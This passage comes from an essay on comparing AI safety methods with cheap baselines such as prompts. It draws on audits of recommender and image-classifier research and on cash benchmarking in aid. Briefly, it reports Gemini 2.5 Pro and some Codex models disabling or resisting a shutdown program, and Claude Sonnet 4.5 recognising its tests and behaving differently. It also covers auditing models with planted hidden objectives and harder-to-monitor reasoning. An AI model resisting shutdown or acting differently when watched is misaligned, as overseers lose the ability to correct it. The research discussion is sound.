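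In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) audited research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They took 18 papers on neural networks from leading conferences, tried to run each one with its original code and data, and succeeded with seven. They kept the networks at the settings their inventors had chosen, and tuned several simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, by trying 35 settings for each.

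The simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for one of these six networks. The seventh network beat all the simple methods, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

The audit also found that one network had done well on a faulty test set supplied by its authors. Popular items were far more common in that set than a random split would produce. On new random splits, the network did worse than the list of popular items on most measures.

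A larger version of the audit had a similar result. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) managed to run the networks from 12 of 26 papers. Long-known simple methods beat eight of the 12. After they added linear models and similar techniques to the baselines, only one network was clearly better, and only on one dataset.

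In their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) reran every method under the same conditions. They studied image classifiers that must work on kinds of pictures they never saw in training, such as sketches after training on photographs. The baseline was plain training, which pools all the training pictures and minimises the average error. They trained 45,900 networks to test the baseline and eight specialised methods on seven datasets, trying 20 random settings each time and repeating the whole study three times.

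Plain training averaged 67.0% and the best specialised method 67.2%. The researchers tried three ways of choosing the settings, and no method beat plain training by more than one point under any of them. The conclusion was the same in a later version of the study, which tested 14 methods.

Plain training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison, but this is weaker evidence because they used a larger network and altered the training pictures in ways that help a model generalise. They accept that the older methods might improve with the same changes. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, adds that information from the test pictures could still leak in if researchers use it to decide which range of settings to search.

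| Field | What the auditors examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid equations | 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver | 60 used a weak baseline |
| Recommender systems | 12 neural methods that would run, from 26 papers | Simple or older methods beat 11 |
| Image classifiers on new kinds of pictures | 8 specialised methods | None beat plain training by more than one point |

We can't apply these rates to AI safety, because all three teams chose fields where they already suspected a problem, and they measured different things. But the audits do show that peer review at good conferences didn't prevent weak baselines, and that the problem can affect most of a field without its researchers noticing.

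### Why weak baselines survive

McGreivy and Hakim blame the freedom researchers have and the incentives they face. Researchers choose the baseline, its settings, the tests and which results to emphasise, and they can often revise these choices after seeing the outcome. Many small decisions can together bias a result even if nobody intends to mislead. A weak baseline also makes a new method look better, which helps the paper get into a leading conference and attract citations, whereas researchers rarely build a career on showing that their own method was unnecessary.

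McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of articles in their field and found 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones.

They also looked at 60 papers on the type of network that was already known to be slow. Only seven reported how its speed compared with a standard solver's. By contrast, 80% of the 76 articles that claimed a faster network mentioned speed in the abstract. Part of this difference comes from how the 76 were chosen, since an article had to compare speeds to be included, but seven in 60 is low even without the comparison.

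Ignorance also contributes to weak comparisons, because choosing a good solver for a particular equation takes years of experience that many machine-learning researchers don't have. Safety researchers have less of an excuse, since anyone who can train a language model can also write it an instruction.

Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that several papers treated one well-known neural network as the baseline to beat, although simple methods outperformed it on one dataset and did almost as well on another. Researchers could then claim progress each time a new network beat the last one.

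Something similar may be happening with SafeChain, which *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Hu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues all use as a baseline. A new method could beat SafeChain comfortably and still be worse than ordinary safety fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, 25.8% of attacks succeeded against the model trained with SafeChain, compared with 9.2% against the model given ordinary safety fine-tuning. In Shen and colleagues' tests, SafeChain did slightly worse than no safety training, though they used only 1,000 SafeChain examples, which may be too few.

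*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that many papers written by AI agents also compare their methods mainly with older or easier baselines. One agent's paper described a data-cleaning method that closely resembled an existing one, ShapleyPipe, but the paper didn't cite ShapleyPipe or compare the two. As agents write more papers, reviewers will have more weak or missing comparisons to catch.

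### What reviewers and funders can ask for

Conferences have already changed how researchers share code. According to Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, by 2019 reviewers were considering reproducibility, and more researchers were publishing the code for their main algorithm. But many still left out the code for the baselines and the tuning, so outsiders could rerun the new method but couldn't check whether the comparison was fair. Conferences that want fair baselines have to ask for them specifically.

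McGreivy and Hakim propose that reviewers reject papers that don't make a fair comparison, but not papers whose method merely fails to beat a baseline. This rule would suit safety research well, and it takes away much of the reason to choose a weak baseline. They also want each paper to explain in a separate passage how its authors chose the baselines and why the comparison is unbiased. For a safety paper, that passage could give the number of prompts the team tried and each method's tuning budget and cost.

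They also suggest registered reports. Reviewers judge the plan before anyone runs the experiments, and the journal or conference promises to publish the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan. McIntosh and Zeitlin did part of this in Rwanda when they publicly named their main outcomes. A safety team would also name its baseline, budget and tests. The drawback is that review delays the experiments, and a new model may appear before the reviewers reply.

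Funders could pay experts to set challenge problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. McGreivy and Hakim give the example of the long-running contest to predict the shapes of proteins. If all teams take the same test, with either a standard baseline or no baseline, none of them can choose a weak baseline to beat.

Benchmark designers can do some of this work for researchers. *RealControlBench* (2026), which tests ways of controlling language models and agents, includes the unmodified model and a plain instruction among its eight baselines, much as AxBench included prompting. Researchers who use such a benchmark can cover the first two items on the checklist with almost no extra effort. They still have to improve the instruction, since a benchmark's standard wording may be far from the best.

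### How to run the missing count

A small team could carry out the audit that AI safety lacks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* sets out a plan for a related audit, which would draw at least 30 alignment papers at random from four areas and score each on five yes-or-no questions. Two people would score every paper separately so that readers can see how often the scorers agree. The same plan would work with the eight items here.

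The 382 safety papers in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* would be a convenient pool, although they cover only three topics. The team would keep those that propose a safety method and read them in full, including the appendices.

Thirty papers would give only a rough answer. If ten of them had a prompt-only arm, the estimate would be 33%, with a margin of error of about 17 points. With 100 papers, the margin would be about nine points. Scoring papers would show how often researchers report a cheap baseline, but to learn how often the baseline would have won, the team would have to rerun some of the experiments, as was done in all three other audits.

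## Deciding what to do when the cheap baseline wins

A developer whose safety method loses to a cheap baseline should usually use the baseline. The main exceptions are methods that catch what the baseline misses and methods that do better under realistic conditions their defenders named in advance. Most objections to judging aid against cash have a counterpart in AI, but some are easier to answer there because a developer can often repeat a test within hours.

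### The date of the survey

An evaluator in rural Tanzania planned to compare a $120 bundle of goods with cash, then dropped the cash group because which one did better would have depended on the date of the survey. The bundle included maize seed, fertiliser, chicks, bed nets and tree seedlings. Families start spending cash almost at once, but the chicks would take six months to lay eggs, the maize nine months to reach harvest, and the trees years to produce timber. Surveys of household consumption usually cover only the past one to four weeks.

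Some invented figures show how much the date can matter. Suppose cash raises a family's consumption by $10 a month for six months and by $2 a month for the next 18. The bundle adds nothing for the first six months and $1 a month from eggs after that, plus $80 from a harvest in month nine.

| Measurement | Gain from cash | Gain from the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Survey in month 3 | $10 | $0 |
| Survey in month 9 | $2 | $81 |
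| Total over 24 months | $96 | $98 |

Each survey has a clear winner, but the totals are almost equal. A donor needs to know the total, and with surveys at two or more dates, they can estimate how fast each effect grows or fades. A survey just after the harvest would also exaggerate the bundle's advantage over no aid, so dropping the cash group doesn't remove the problem.

Early results can also matter in themselves. McIntosh and Zeitlin would have preferred to measure Gikuriro's effects later, but they point out that children outgrow such programmes within a few years, so it is important to show that a programme can help them quickly.

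For AI, the equivalent question is whether an effect survives further training or long use. Prompts can weaken over a long conversation, and ordinary fine-tuning can undo unlearning, so a single test on a new model could favour either the safety method or the baseline. But a developer can save copies of a model after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps of further training and test them all. This shows how the effect changes and costs little more than the training itself. The developer should choose these points in advance, based on how customers will use the model.

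Judging a method's durability also means counting the cost of redoing it for a new model. In the earlier chatbot example, the company could reuse its labelled examples but would have to spend $8,000 on training and tuning each time it changed models. If it used the prompt instead, it could copy the prompt across and spend at most $4,000 retuning it.

### Several outcomes

McIntosh and Zeitlin reject the idea that cash is a simple index fund for development, because investors in an index fund want only profit, while aid has many goals. They prefer a benchmark that "quantifies tradeoffs rather than picking a winner". For example, a policymaker who chooses Gikuriro over cash transfers that cost the same has to believe that families' extra savings are worth their extra debt and lower consumption.

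Funders also have their own goals. Patsalides (2018), in *USAID cautiously optimistic about cash benchmarking*, wrote as a USAID official that the agency had to consider cost-effectiveness alongside national security, partner countries' priorities, and whether those countries could eventually pay for their own development. These concerns are legitimate, but an agency with several goals and no stated weights can defend almost any programme by pointing to whichever goal it serves. The best answer is for the agency to set the weights before the results arrive.

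The chatbot example shows how to do this for a safety method. At equal cost, the training method kept correct answers one percentage point more often than the prompt when users wrongly objected, but accepted valid corrections five points less often. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, training is better only when wrong objections are more than five times as common as valid ones. The company can estimate that ratio from its own conversations. It must still decide how much the prompt's added delay matters.

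### Small effects and the cost of another comparator

Small effects require large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a simple trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

**n = 16 × σ² ÷ δ²**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference to detect. If the difference is a quarter as large, the sample has to be 16 times as big.

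The Tanzanian trial had 2,000 households, enough to detect a change in consumption of roughly $12 a month. Detecting a change of $3 a month would have taken 32,000 households, and the evaluator estimated that adding a cash group would have doubled that to 64,000. A third group the same size as the other two would bring the total to only 48,000. But the difference between two programmes that both work is often smaller than the effect of either, so detecting it might take even more than 64,000 households.

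McIntosh and Zeitlin's work suggests that a donor who only wants to compare a programme with cash of equal cost can save money by skipping very large payments. The precision of that comparison comes mainly from households given cash payments that cost about as much as the programme.

When even this is too expensive, a simple calculation can show how much good a programme would have to do to match cash. If a charity spends $2,000 to deliver $300 worth of farm equipment, each dollar of equipment has to do as much good as about $6.67 in cash, ignoring the cost of delivering the cash. Existing studies may show whether such a return is plausible.

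Sample size is a smaller obstacle for most AI comparisons. For a yes-or-no score near 80%, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so detecting a one-point difference between two chatbots takes about 25,600 questions for each. At $10 per million tokens, 25,600 answers of 500 tokens cost about $128. Writing that many good questions is harder, and repeated training runs cost more than repeated answers, but adding a prompt-only group requires no new questions or training runs.

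Auditing games are an exception, because each test model takes a lot of work to build. Marks (2025) estimates in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that one model with a hidden objective took 8 to 12 months of full-time work by one person, though another of similar quality might take 1.5 to 3 months. But once the model exists, adding a cheap baseline to the game takes little extra work.

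### What cash cannot buy

Sometimes a programme should beat cash because recipients can't buy the same thing, or would buy too little of it. A family can't buy a national disease-tracking system, for example, and many people undervalue preventive care such as bed nets, even though they can buy it. In one study, raising the price of a net by 55 cents reduced the share of people who took one by 23 percentage points.

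Part of the case for the Tanzanian bundle was that it included goods local shops didn't sell, which the charity bought on world markets. In a pilot, 40 households received cash and spent most of it on home repairs. When they later learned about the bundle, most said they would have preferred it to the cash.

These are good reasons to expect a programme to win, and a donor can often test them. One test is to let people choose between the bundle and cash, then adjust the amount of cash until half choose each. This could take weeks instead of years. But it would undervalue goods that people overlook, such as the deworming pills and vitamin A supplements that the Tanzanian households had no interest in.

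User choice has a similar flaw as a test of AI safety. People who enjoy flattery may well choose the sycophantic chatbot, so users' choices can't show whether a method for reducing sycophancy is worthwhile.

The closest AI equivalent of a missing market is a model with published weights, because its developer can't make anyone use a prompt or filter. AI safety also has public goods. A set of test models helps every laboratory that uses it, but a company that counts only its own benefit may not pay for one. A foundation or government could reasonably pay instead, provided it estimates the number of likely users and checks that a simpler shared tool wouldn't serve them as well.

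### Whether the prompt will work on the next model

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While the model was solving mathematics problems, a message warned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown program first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team read the model's written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

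The prompt worked completely on that model. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Many safety researchers worry more about future models than current ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. Simple monitoring may also become less effective. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

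This is a good argument for retesting prompts, but a weak one for choosing a more complicated method today. The complicated method may also fail on the next model, and some baselines improve as models do. For example, prompting beat steering by a wider margin on the larger Gemma models, probably because those models follow instructions better.

A developer can run the same comparison on several generations of models to look for a trend. If a method trails the prompt by 12 points on the first, eight on the second and four on the third, it is worth testing on the fourth. If the gap is growing, the method's defenders need a specific reason to expect a reversal.

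### Methods that fail in different ways

A weaker method can still be useful if it catches what the baseline misses. Suppose a filter misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, and a new method misses 300. The share that gets past both is:

**P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(method misses, given that the filter missed)**

If the filter and the method fail independently, both miss 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, of attacks, so the combination misses only 30. If the method fails on every attack the filter misses, the combination still misses 100. A developer can measure this overlap by testing the method on the attacks that got past the filter.

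Adding the method to the filter also has to work better than spending the same money on a better filter. In the job-training trial, the fair comparison for training plus $410 was the $750 payment, which cost about the same. Because two safeguards usually refuse more harmless requests than one, the developer should compare the combination with the better filter when both refuse the same share of harmless requests.

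In the comments on Marks's post, the researcher Fabien Roger expects an auditing method to succeed nearly always on some test models and almost never on others, and suggests that progress could mean finding a different trick for each kind of problem. An average score could hide the value of a tool that does badly overall but is the only one to solve a particular problem, so researchers should report results for each kind of problem as well as the average.

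### Whether to judge research by its scores

Some research aims to understand models and may not become useful for years. Should losing to a cheap baseline today count against it?

Marks argues that alignment researchers often can't tell whether their work is succeeding. People who design training algorithms have scores that most of the field agrees on, while alignment researchers depend heavily on the opinions of a few leading figures. For auditing, Marks proposes scoring each new tool by how much it raises an AI investigator's success rate on a standard set of test models.

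Marks doesn't claim that this score is ready. In August 2025, there was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and Marks's team had used it both to improve its investigators and to score them. AuditBench has since added 56 models, but researchers planted the behaviours in all of these models. Marks warns that tools might work only on planted problems, and suggests also using faults discovered after a model's release, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

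The researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagrees with the whole approach. Ngo argues that great science produces new concepts, and that nobody can list in advance the problems those concepts will solve. Before Darwin, predicting which puzzles evolution would explain would have been about as hard as inventing the theory. Ngo also thinks a bad measure is worse than none because it misleads researchers. Ngo wants new researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does.

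Marks agrees with Ngo about bad measures, but replies that Ngo's argument would count against proposing any concrete problem, with or without a score. Marks thinks solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt supports the proposal but notes that simply testing current models' behaviour works very well because they are bad at hiding their aims. Greenblatt doesn't expect such tests to work on the systems that cause the most concern. If so, the score would favour the cheap baseline for a reason that may not last. Researchers can respond by building test models that hide their aims better.

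Google DeepMind's team reached its pragmatic position partly through its work on sparse autoencoders, which it pursued for much of 2024. At the time it measured progress largely by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations, but it now thinks it learned much more from testing them on practical tasks. It recommends starting with prompts, steering, linear probes and the model's written reasoning, and developing a new method only when these fail.

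The team also suggests a limit on open-ended research. After about two weeks, researchers should look for a task that can confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the work once, then move on. The team accepts that undirected research might produce bigger breakthroughs and wants some people to continue it. But it thinks too many people already do it because they enjoy it.

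Gao (2025), who works at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for trying to understand models completely. A developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will stop working. Gao compares working without that understanding to fixing broken software by changing settings at random until the problem goes away.

Gao also wants measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team trained its models to be easier to interpret, so the results aren't directly comparable. By the strictest measures Gao knows of, every existing technique scores zero.

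Research aimed at understanding models has sometimes led to practical improvements later. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several examples, including a 2013 study that used a new way of examining image classifiers to build a better one. These examples show that such research can be useful, but a list of successes doesn't show how often it is, and better image classifiers aren't evidence of better safety.

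Much of this disagreement is about what to study, while a comparison with a cheap baseline mainly shows what to use now. A company can protect its users with a prompt and still pay for research on why models misbehave. But the hope of understanding models better later is no reason to rely on a weaker safeguard now. The research also needs its own test, such as whether it helps researchers make correct predictions that they couldn't make from the transcript alone.

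### Name the conditions where the baseline fails

Nearly all of these objections imply that the baseline won because the test was too easy, too early or too narrow. A defender of the losing method who believes this should state the conditions under which the baseline will fail, then run the comparison under them.

Some methods that generally lose to a cheap baseline still beat it in particular settings. Steering usually does worse than prompting, but it did clearly better on the larger Gemma models when users told the model to ignore its instructions.

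In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. The model could also spot text written by a language model, which ruled out most easy ways of making the tests more realistic. Researchers instead subtracted a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Google DeepMind's team couldn't think of an alternative it expected to work better. The team notes that such a vector could itself cause misbehaviour, but doubts that it did here.

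Other methods have failed the same test. For instance, sparse autoencoder probes did no better on average than simpler classifiers in any of the four harder conditions that researchers chose.

Sometimes the original test gives the baseline an unrealistic advantage. In Anthropic's first auditing game, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective and received some of its training data. Google DeepMind's team points out that a small part of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever search. Real training data might not contain such clues, so it would be fair to repeat the test without them.

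A defender can also abuse this approach by trying many conditions and reporting only the favourable ones. If a method and a baseline are equally good, and a team compares them under 20 independent conditions at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that the method will win significantly at least once. The team should name its conditions before seeing the results and report the results for all of them. It should also choose conditions that a real user or attacker could create, and improve the baseline for those conditions too.

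Researchers can imitate a few of the conditions that don't exist yet. To study a future AI whose work humans can't judge, Google DeepMind's team suggests forbidding researchers to read a current model's answers and letting only a weaker model see them. When no reasonable imitation is possible, the method's advantage is a hypothesis that a funder can pay to investigate, but a company shouldn't count it as protection.

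### From the result to a decision

A loss to the baseline doesn't have to end a project. Patsalides reports that after the first cash trial, USAID's office in Rwanda changed its water and sanitation work to give priority to clean water and contact families more often about their habits. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because it thought that, although they were useful for discovering unexpected things inside models, they didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

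The table applies to comparisons made at equal cost, with a well-tuned baseline and an agreed limit on lost capability. Every retest needs a date and a stated result that would end the project. Otherwise, retesting can become a way to avoid stopping.

| Result | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The method clearly beats the best cheap baseline | Adopt the method, and repeat the comparison when the model changes | Trained classifiers against prompted ones for blocking jailbreaks |
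| The method loses alone, but adding it to the baseline beats spending the same money on a better baseline | Combine them | A weaker filter that catches different attacks |
| The method wins on some outcomes and loses on others | Adopt it only if the weights set in advance favour it | The chatbot that keeps correct answers but rejects valid corrections |
| The difference is too small to detect | Use whichever is simpler, and retest only if the answer could change the decision | The one-point difference between training and prompting |
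| The baseline wins, but there is a specific reason to expect it to fail elsewhere | Use the baseline now, and retest under the named conditions | Steering, when users try to override the prompt |
| Neither one beats the untreated model | Stop using both for this goal, and look for another approach | Gikuriro and small cash payments for children's growth within a year |
| The baseline also wins under the named conditions, and the method adds nothing to it | Stop, and publish the result | Sparse autoencoder probes for detecting known concepts |
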